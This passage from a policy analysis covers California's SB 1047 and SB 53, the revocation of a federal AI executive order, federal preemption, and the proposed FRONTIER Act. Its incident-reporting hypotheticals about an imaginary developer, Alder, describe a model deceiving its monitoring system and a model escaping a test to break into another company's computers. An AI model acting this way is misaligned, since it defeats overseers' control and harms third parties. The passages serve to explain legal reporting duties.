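| 1 January 2025 | Security, shutdown and protocol duties before training; risk assessment, safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky releases; compliance statements; incident reports; customer checks; whistleblower protections |
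| 1 January 2026 | Yearly outside audits; penalties based on the cost of training; the Board of Frontier Models |
| By 1 January 2027 | State regulations on compute thresholds and audits; state safety guidance |

xAI might have been the first company to face many of these duties. By the earlier estimates, its Grok 3, released in February 2025, was well above both of the bill's thresholds. The training had probably begun before 1 January, so xAI could have argued that the duties before training did not apply to it. But it would still have had to meet the bill's duties on risk assessment and safeguards before the release. It would have had to send the Attorney General a compliance statement by the end of March at the latest.

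Enforcement would have been weaker in the first year. If xAI had released the model without an assessment, the Attorney General could have sued for a court order, and for damages if the violation had caused harm. The penalties based on computing cost would have applied only to violations from 2026 on.

If SB 1047 had become law, the revocation would have made California's filings more important. While both regimes were in force, developers would have described their security and their tests for dangerous capabilities to both the state and federal governments. After 20 January, only California would have had a standing legal right to that information. It would also have had the only compulsory checks on customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, because the federal cloud rule never took effect.

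SB 1047 would not have filled every gap the revocation left. No government would have received regular reports on developers' training plans, who owned their model weights, or where their computing clusters were and how much computing power they had. Specialised biology models trained with more than 10²³ operations would no longer have been subject to federal reporting, and California's rules would have applied only to those that were also large and expensive enough to be covered models.

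SB 1047's references to the AI Safety Institute would have caused few problems after the renaming. A court would probably have read them to mean CAISI, which had taken over the institute's work within NIST. A developer might have argued that the institute no longer existed, but this would have made little difference because the bill separately required developers to consider NIST's guidance.

A change in the substance of federal guidance would have mattered more. The bill required California's audit rules and safety guidance to be at least consistent with guidance from the institute and NIST. It did not make clear whether this meant the guidance that existed in 2024 or the guidance current when the state wrote its rules. Under the second interpretation, a federal withdrawal of advice on biological risks would have lowered California's minimum standard without any change to state law.

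The bill also required the state agency to consider similar federal compute thresholds when it updated its own. The federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would no longer have existed when the agency prepared the update due by 1 January 2027. The closest federal replacement was the 2026 order's classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, which would have been little help in choosing a compute limit.

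### Two readings of the revocation

The revocation can be read as proof that California should not have relied on an executive order. The federal duty operated for less than a year before Trump ended it, and a change of president would not have ended the duties in SB 1047.

It is not clear that California relied on the order, since Newsom did not argue in his veto message that federal reporting made a state law unnecessary. Biden's order also set no binding safety standard for models, so that gap already existed when Newsom vetoed the bill. The revocation strengthened the case for a state reporting law, but it does not show that SB 1047's compute threshold or release ban was the right policy.

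On the other reading, voters elected a president with a different AI policy, and states should not undo his choice. This argument has some force, because revoking an order is as legitimate as issuing one. A company might reasonably object if California reimposed a duty that the federal government had just removed. Later policy also suggests the administration had a settled preference for voluntary measures. The Congressional Research Service finds that the June 2026 order broadly continues a federal approach that has relied largely on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing powers.

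The January orders provide weaker support. Neither states a policy on state AI laws or explains why the government no longer needed reports on frontier models. The Bureau also kept the reporting rule on its agenda for months afterwards, which would be odd if the administration had firmly decided against such reports.

Federal policy also kept changing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two June 2026 directives as a move towards a "more cautious, custodial stance". The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June order resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. A state that changed its laws with each shift in federal policy might have repealed its safety duties in 2025 and started rebuilding them in 2026.

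The second reading also equates ending a federal duty with deciding that nobody should impose a similar one. Executive Order 14148 cancelled instructions to federal agencies and left California's own elected legislature free to decide whether the state still wanted the information.

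## California's case for SB 53 after the revocation

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 and eight months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The veto, an expert report that Newsom commissioned before the 2024 election, and bargaining with industry shaped the new law. There is little evidence in the record that California was replacing lost federal rules. The revocation had a narrower effect, because it removed federal reports that SB 53 would partly have duplicated.

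### How the argument about Washington changed

In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 argued that California should not wait for a Congress that was unlikely to act. Their argument did not depend on a presidential order, so the revocation did not weaken it.

Newsom's position shifted more. In his veto message, he had cited the AI Safety Institute's work and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. A year later, in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) justified state action by citing the "absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework and national AI safety standards". He did not mention the institute or its successor, CAISI. The Office of the Governor of California was blunter in its press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), where it blamed the federal government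 for failing to enact a sensible AI policy and claimed that SB 53 "fills this gap".

That gap existed before the revocation, because Executive Order 14110 had never set safety standards. Neither his message nor the press release mentions the order.

The California Legislature did not mention federal action in the findings, or stated reasons, at the start of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It compared the new duties with companies' existing voluntary practices. The major developers published safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so the legislature concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. Wiener also did not mention federal action in his statement for the bill's September hearing or his comment in the governor's press release, and argued in both that safety and innovation are compatible.

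In a support letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

### The working group's report

Newsom objected, among other things, that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. In September 2024 he asked three experts to supply one: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice. Their group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final report on 17 June.

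In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know about their models and outsiders check it. They do not argue for or against any bill. Their main instruments are public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They also take a broader view of evidence than Newsom's veto message might suggest, arguing that policymakers can rely on modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as well as on harms that have already happened.

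The report also describes what had changed since the veto. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. This evidence partly addressed Lofgren's complaint that the risks were speculative. But most of it came from the companies, which was why the group wanted independent checks.

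The report's survey of AI policy around the world calls Executive Order 14110 "since-rescinded", but the report does not use the order's loss as an argument for state law. It anticipates California working alongside federal institutions, and suggests that states could use federal expertise and testing infrastructure for standardised evaluations. It also supports leaving room in state policy for federal action that gives consumers comparable protection. Its historical example of tobacco shows why the protection should be comparable, since weaker federal rules displaced states' attempts to respond firmly to tobacco's dangers.

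### Separating the causes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), presents the bill as a way to carry out the working group's recommendations. By the committee's September hearing, legislators had removed the bill's outside audit requirement and narrowed it in many other ways to address opponents' concerns.

| Difference from SB 1047 | Main cause |
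|---|---|
| Disclosure replaces a duty to prevent harm | The veto and the working group |
| Reporting of incidents and risks from models used internally | The working group, building on SB 1047's incident reports |
| Company revenue replaces training cost | Concern for startups |
| No outside audits, and much smaller penalties | Industry opposition |
| A way to comply through federal incident rules | Concern about duplicate rules, which the working group and Newsom shared |
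| No current federal reports covering the same ground | The revocation |

SB 53 also departs from the working group's advice. The experts had warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. They had also recommended a safe harbour, or legal protection, for independent researchers who test models for dangers, but SB 53 does not create one.

The revocation's effect is clearest in the reports that SB 53 requires. If the order had survived, developers would have reported their security and tests for dangerous capabilities confidentially to the federal government and published summaries for the California public. Large developers would also have sent California confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, in addition to the quarterly federal notices that the Bureau of Industry and Security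 had proposed. These confidential state summaries are the closest replacement for the federal reports, but they don't cover training plans, the ownership of model weights or the location of computing clusters.

SB 53 lets California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services share incident and whistleblower reports with the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. It gives federal agencies no right to demand the reports.

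The revocation also removed a federal definition that California might have followed. When the Department of Technology recommends updates to SB 53's definitions, it must align them with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the state law's purposes. The department would have trouble copying the federal government's 2026 test for covered frontier models, because the federal benchmark is classified and the department must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

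### What SB 53 requires

Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. Most of SB 53's duties apply to large frontier developers, those above both its compute and revenue thresholds. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, protect its weights and respond to incidents. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

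SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

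Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller companies' reports cover basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Employees responsible for managing these risks can report serious dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues without retaliation. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation.

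The next table shows what became of SB 1047's main provisions.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped; large developers must follow their own published framework |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audits | Dropped; large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators |
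| Customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models and power to change compute thresholds | Dropped; the Department of Technology makes recommendations |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept in weaker form, normally within 15 days |
| Penalties of up to 10 or 30 per cent of computing cost | Replaced by up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept, with new protections for employees who manage catastrophic risk |
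| Planning for the CalCompute public computing cluster | Kept |

The July version would at least have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final law omits that requirement too. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million late in the process. A $1 million penalty is about 0.7 per cent of the computing cost of the $139 million training run in the earlier example.

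Even with these concessions, the bill lost its unanimous support in the Senate. An earlier text had passed 37 to 0, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a 29 to 8 Senate vote to accept the final version on 13 September. The reception in Congress was warmer than in 2024, The Hill reported. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led a bipartisan effort on federal AI recommendations, welcomed the added transparency, according to Stocktonia.

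### How a federal rule can replace a state duty

SB 53 lets developers satisfy the state's incident reporting rules by meeting a federal standard instead. Newsom cited this clause in his signing message as the bill's way of avoiding duplicate requirements. Under section 22757.13, the process has five steps:

1. The federal government issues a law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents. Its standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to send any reports to California.
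2. The Office of Emergency Services designates the federal document by adopting a regulation. The office may do this but does not have to.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares its intention to the office.
4. The state treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates the state law.
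5. The arrangement ends for a developer that withdraws its declaration. It ends for everyone if the office revokes the designation, which it must do once the federal document no longer qualifies.

Suppose the Commerce Department publishes voluntary guidance that asks developers to report the same kinds of incident to CAISI within 72 hours, and to warn the police within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger. The Office of Emergency Services can designate this guidance because it is at least as strict as California's rule. Without the 24-hour warning, the guidance would be stricter than California's rule for most incidents but looser for the most urgent ones, and the office would have to decide whether the two were still substantially equivalent.

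The office designates the guidance, and Alder, the imaginary developer, declares that it will comply. On 1 March Alder discovers that a model has deceived its monitoring system in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Alder reports this to CAISI on 3 March and has no further duty to report it to California. The state has given up its own copy of the report, so the Office of Emergency Services may never hear about the incident unless a federal agency passes the information on.

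If Alder waits until 9 March, it breaks state law, because it chose the federal standard and missed that deadline, even though California's ordinary deadline would have been 16 March. CAISI cannot punish a company for ignoring voluntary guidance, but California made the guidance binding on companies that opt in by designating it. California's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million if Alder is a large frontier developer, though Alder might argue that the penalty clause covers a failure to report, not a report that arrived eight days after discovery.

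If a new president withdraws the guidance, the Office of Emergency Services has to revoke the designation, and Alder must again report to California. This requires no new legislation. But SB 53 sets no deadline for the revocation, so Alder might for a while be following guidance that the federal government had withdrawn.

Executive Order 14110 would probably not have qualified, because neither the order nor the proposed rule under it had a deadline for reporting incidents. The main federal measures of 2026 are also poor candidates. Executive Order 14409's framework is about access to models before release, and the White House accord is about companies' internal controls and auditors.

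Under the enacted clause, a designation covers only section 22757.13, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the office could designate federal rules as complying with "this bill". A developer that uses the designation must still publish its framework and transparency reports, send the summaries on internal use and protect whistleblowers. If Congress adopted equivalent rules on those subjects, California's legislature would have to change the law to recognise them, and Newsom encouraged it to do so in that event.

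### Objections and replies

OpenAI asked California in 2025 for a much broader exemption that would count federal or international commitments as compliance with state requirements. A company that sells the same model everywhere could then negotiate once with an expert body and avoid writing similar documents for several governments. A demanding international commitment might also protect Californians better than a weak state law.

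Commitments vary in what they require and how binding they are. If a testing agreement with CAISI had been enough, a developer could have given the government early access to its models and avoided publishing a safety framework. The public would have learned less, and the company and CAISI could have renegotiated the terms between themselves.

SB 53 partly addresses OpenAI's concern. A developer can put its transparency report inside the longer document it already publishes about a new model, and its framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards. One set of documents could therefore serve several governments. But the equivalence clause covers only federal laws, regulations and guidance, so an international commitment or a private agreement with a federal agency would not qualify by itself.

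Other opponents wanted the federal government to lead. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, praised SB 53's provisions for startups but objected that it regulated how companies develop the technology, according to Lima-Strong in Tech Policy Press. He said that talks in Congress about a federal standard were encouraging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who supported the bill, also told reporters that federal standards were still essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The two sides disagreed about what to do in the meantime, and by then opponents could no longer argue that a federal reporting duty already covered part of what the bill would require.

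In a joint letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued more specifically that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited the working group's warning about small companies such as China's DeepSeek. This is a good criticism of the revenue threshold, but the groups overstate the problem by treating smaller frontier developers as outside the law, because those developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

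The groups also feared that hackers or foreign governments might steal the confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to staff who need them, but these protections don't ensure that the state's systems are secure. A developer could reduce the danger by writing a vague summary, but that would also make the summary less useful.

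Critics' remaining complaints were about fairness. They wanted 60 days to fix violations, more time to investigate incidents, and no $1 million penalties for paperwork errors. SB 53 gives no grace period for fixing violations. It does let developers amend an incident report as they learn more, so the 15-day deadline applies to a short first account rather than a finished investigation. The size of a penalty must also depend on how serious the violation was.

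### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its confidentiality rules limit what the public can learn about its first year. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised report on incidents until 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General's first report on whistleblowers is due from the same date.

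A low number of incidents would not prove that little had gone wrong. Suppose someone steals Alder's model weights but nobody has yet been hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. An earlier version counted any theft of weights, but legislators narrowed the category in the last round of amendments.

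Similarly, suppose one of Alder's models escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, causing $10 million of damage but no injuries. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Alder would still have to report the incident if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls and this had materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model had escaped through a security gap without deceiving anyone, Alder probably would not have to report it to the state.

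The published documents are easier to examine, but it is hard to tell whether they exist because of the law. Anthropic wrote in its support letter that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, so a framework published in 2026 might have appeared anyway. The law's influence would be clearer if a developer weakened its framework and had to publish the new version and justify the change, or if the Attorney General sued a large developer for breaking its own promises. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case for a civil penalty.

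California has already added to the law with SB 813, a bill on independent assessments of AI safety risks that Newsom signed. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". He cited federal inaction to justify his bill, which the legislature had not done in SB 53's findings.

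## Whether federal action can override a state frontier AI law

Congress could override SB 53 by passing a law, but a president cannot do so by executive order. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has opposed state AI laws with lawsuits, funding conditions and agency statements, and two members of the House have drafted a bill that would override most of SB 53. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the bill, and no court appears to have ruled on whether federal law overrides a state law on frontier models.

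### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Sometimes Congress writes into a statute that it displaces state law, which is called express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.

Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with its own. In a 1983 case brought by Pacific Gas & Electric, the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety. The Court still upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had an economic reason for it, the unknown cost of storing the waste.

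Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The Supreme Court gave an example of the first kind in 1963. If a federal rule banned the sale of avocados with more than 7 per cent oil and California banned those with less than 8 per cent, no grower could satisfy both. The Court found a conflict of the second kind in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). It struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because the law interfered with the flexible control over sanctions that Congress had given the president.

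A federal agency's regulation can also displace state law if Congress gave the agency the necessary power. A presidential order without a statute behind it generally cannot. In 2005, President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to an international court's decision about Mexican nationals on death row. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas could refuse, because neither a statute nor a treaty gave the president that power. The main exception is in foreign affairs, where the Court in 2003 blocked a California law requiring insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies because the law interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. In *Medellín*, the Court treated that presidential power as a narrow one to settle claims with other countries.

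An executive order can still direct agencies to use their existing powers, such as suing a state, proposing regulations, or attaching conditions to grants where a statute allows it.

### SB 1047 and the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 had no clause displacing state laws, and Congress had passed no statute on frontier models. The order's reporting duty and voluntary guidance also fell far short of occupying the field. A developer could have obeyed both the order and SB 1047 by sending confidential answers to the Commerce Department and publishing a redacted protocol in California.

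SB 1047 would probably have survived a claim that it obstructed a federal purpose, on the reasoning of *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over a boat without a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require guards. A challenger could have argued that the federal government had deliberately kept AI testing voluntary, as in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). There, federal rules had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Court blocked a lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags. But the Transportation Department had explained in detail why it wanted a mix of restraints, while the 2023 order contained no comparable decision that developers should be free to skip safety tests.

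A challenger might also have pointed to national defence, since California's release ban could have delayed a model that the military needed. Section 22603(j) of SB 1047's enrolled text dealt with part of this problem. For example, the Defense Department might have bought a version of a model from Alder, the imaginary developer, under a contract that forbade Alder to keep any means of switching it off. The clause would have exempted that version from California's shutdown requirement, because the contract and the requirement strictly conflicted. A contract that merely made compliance expensive would not have qualified. The exemption covered only section 22603, so the rules on computing clusters and whistleblowers had no such exception.

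Section 22608 made the bill's duties cumulative with those under other laws, which shows that California did not mean to replace federal rules. But federal law preempts a conflicting state law regardless of what the state intended.

Under Section 22609, the chapter did not apply "to the extent that it is preempted". This mostly restated the Constitution, since federal law can preempt a state law whether or not the state includes such a clause. The clause was useful in practice because the words "to the extent" suggested that a court should remove only the conflicting part.

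### The Defense Production Act's liability shield

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a person from damages or penalties for any act or omission that results, directly or indirectly, from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds that rule, regulation or order invalid. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about manufacturers of Agent Orange, the Supreme Court described the section as a defence to liability, not a promise by the government to reimburse a company that lost in court.

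The shield would have made little difference to SB 1047 in 2024, because the 2023 order used the Act only to collect information. Answering a federal survey would not have caused Alder to neglect its safeguards or miss a state deadline. At most, the shield might have helped if someone had sued Alder for giving the government confidential material.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act could have mattered more if the government had used the Act's separate power to put defence orders first. Suppose the government ordered a developer, Alder, to deliver a model for military use in June, and Alder could not finish California's pre-release assessment until August. Section 707 should have protected Alder from state penalties for the June delivery, but not for releasing the model to the public at the same time. The section covers damages and penalties but does not mention injunctions, so if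 California had asked a court to stop the delivery, Alder would have had to rely on ordinary conflict preemption.

### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until one exists, for action against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. It criticises Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but does not mention SB 53.

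The order gives five jobs to federal officials, each resting on a different power.

| Step | Power behind it | Possible effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | Power to sue | None unless a court rules against the state |
| Conditions on broadband money and other grants | Laws that govern each grant | California could lose money but keep the law |
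| Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models | Communications laws | Could displace state disclosure rules, if the commission has authority over AI models |
| Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement | Ban on deceptive business practices | Slight, because SB 53 does not regulate what models tell users |
| Advisers to draft a legislative recommendation | President's power to propose laws | None unless Congress acts |

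The task force may argue that a state law is preempted by existing federal regulations, unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or is "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment. The Attorney General can use that judgment to choose which laws to challenge, but a court must still rule on each challenge. A preemption claim against SB 53 would need a federal rule that conflicts with it, but the federal government's main measures on frontier models are voluntary.

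The interstate commerce argument is also weak. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though most of those pigs come from other states. The Court held that the law's effects outside California were not enough on their own to strike it down. SB 53 applies the same rules to developers inside and outside California.

A free speech claim, which is separate from preemption, is probably the more serious threat. The White House told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. California could reply that SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts about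 safety procedures and tests, which are more like ordinary product disclosures than opinions on controversial speech. A company might still object to publishing its judgement of how dangerous its model is.

The funding conditions apply to the remaining money in the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, a $42.5 billion fund for extending internet access. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose "non-deployment" money, which pays for things other than building networks, but only as far as federal law allows. Congress sets the terms of federal grants, and an agency cannot freely add its own. For other grants, agencies were to consider requiring states either to have no conflicting AI law or to promise not to enforce it while they received the money. California could therefore agree to suspend SB 53, but the order could not suspend the law without the state's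 agreement.

The Federal Communications Commission's task is the closest to SB 53's subject because it concerns reporting and disclosure. The commission regulates communications by wire and radio, and no statute clearly gives it power over how companies develop AI models. Its 90-day period to open a proceeding would begin only when the Commerce Department published its list of state laws.

### The White House framework and the trade commission's statement

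The White House released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework recommends that states not regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It also recommends that states not penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully. It would preserve generally applicable child protection laws.

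The framework is a recommendation to Congress and has no legal force. If Congress adopted it, SB 53 would be an obvious target, because it regulates developers' conduct before and after release. The framework's reference to foreign policy resembles the argument used successfully against California's Holocaust insurance law, but that law disrupted agreements the president had signed with other governments.

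The Federal Trade Commission was due to issue its policy statement by 11 March 2026. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed version, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

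Under the commission's theory, as the December order framed it, a state forces a company to deceive customers when it requires changes to a model's truthful outputs. Congress banned deceptive practices, and that ban could displace a state law that conflicts with it. But a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets a statute, and a court would decide for itself whether the conflict existed. Even if the theory is right, it hardly affects SB 53, which does not require developers to change a model's answers and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

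### Lawsuits and political pressure

The best chance of an early ruling came from Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. In June, Broadband Breakfast described the administration's campaign as "stalled in the courts", but it cited state officials' threats of litigation and no court decision. In late November, it was still asking whether the task force or the trade commission's theory would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

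Colorado's retreat suggests that a lawsuit can work without a judgment, though legislators may have had other reasons to change an unpopular law. In Utah the administration did not need to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a Republican bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold, $500 million revenue test and 15-day incident deadline as SB 53. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later won a Senate seat and plans to reintroduce it.

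### The Great American AI Act

Only Congress can remove the uncertainty, and its first attempt failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have replaced those laws with almost nothing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported it. A year later he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who favoured stronger oversight, proposed federal safety duties in exchange for limits on the states.

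Their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, appeared on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, and admit licensed outside auditors every six months. It would also have established CAISI in statute, given it oversight of these duties, and provided it with $300 million over three years. That averages $100 million a year, ten times what Congress gave the AI Safety Institute for 2024.

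In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while sparing laws of general applicability and rules that apply after deployment. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office also named AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, and parts of SB 942, the state's law on labelling AI-generated content.

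California therefore could not have enforced SB 53's developer duties for three years, but they would have remained in state law. If Congress had not renewed the draft's main provisions, the federal duties and the freeze on state laws would both have expired, and California could have enforced SB 53 again.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared the arrangement to the Clean Air Act, because state attorneys general could receive developers' confidential reports and help enforce the federal rules. The federal government would therefore not be "a single point of failure". This would address part of the problem that the 2025 revocation exposed, since a new president could not repeal the statute and a state could sue if federal officials neglected it.

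Critics attacked the draft from several sides. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research organisation, opposed passing it as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the technology industry would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. Their fear was reasonable because a ban on regulating how models are built invites disputes over many rules that affect both design and use.

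### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft because it covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of the Democrats, Scott Peters, had signed the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047.

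The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger companies would have further duties, which depend on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

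| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department, and report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to assessment by a licensed verification organisation at least every six months |

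The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework. The verification organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require either check.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. SB 1047's release ban had a similar aim, but it required the developer to judge the risk and the Attorney General to go to court.

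CAISI no longer has a central role in this version. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verification organisations. The bill neither mentions nor funds CAISI, and fees from large developers would pay only for the registration system.

### The bar on state rules in section 9(b)

The FRONTIER Act's limit on the states is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date. Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit was in the June draft,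 so his objection applies with more force to the bill as introduced.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The clause itself is less clear, because "new" could mean any state obligation, one that goes beyond the federal duties, or one that a state creates after the bill becomes law. SB 53 would survive under the last reading because it is already in force. The word "enforce" and the sponsors' summary count against that reading, but California could still argue for it in court.

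If the clause does cover SB 53, it would leave a gap, because it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its framework rules that day, but no federal framework would be due until 1 March 2028. The federal system for receiving incident reports might not exist until 28 August 2027.

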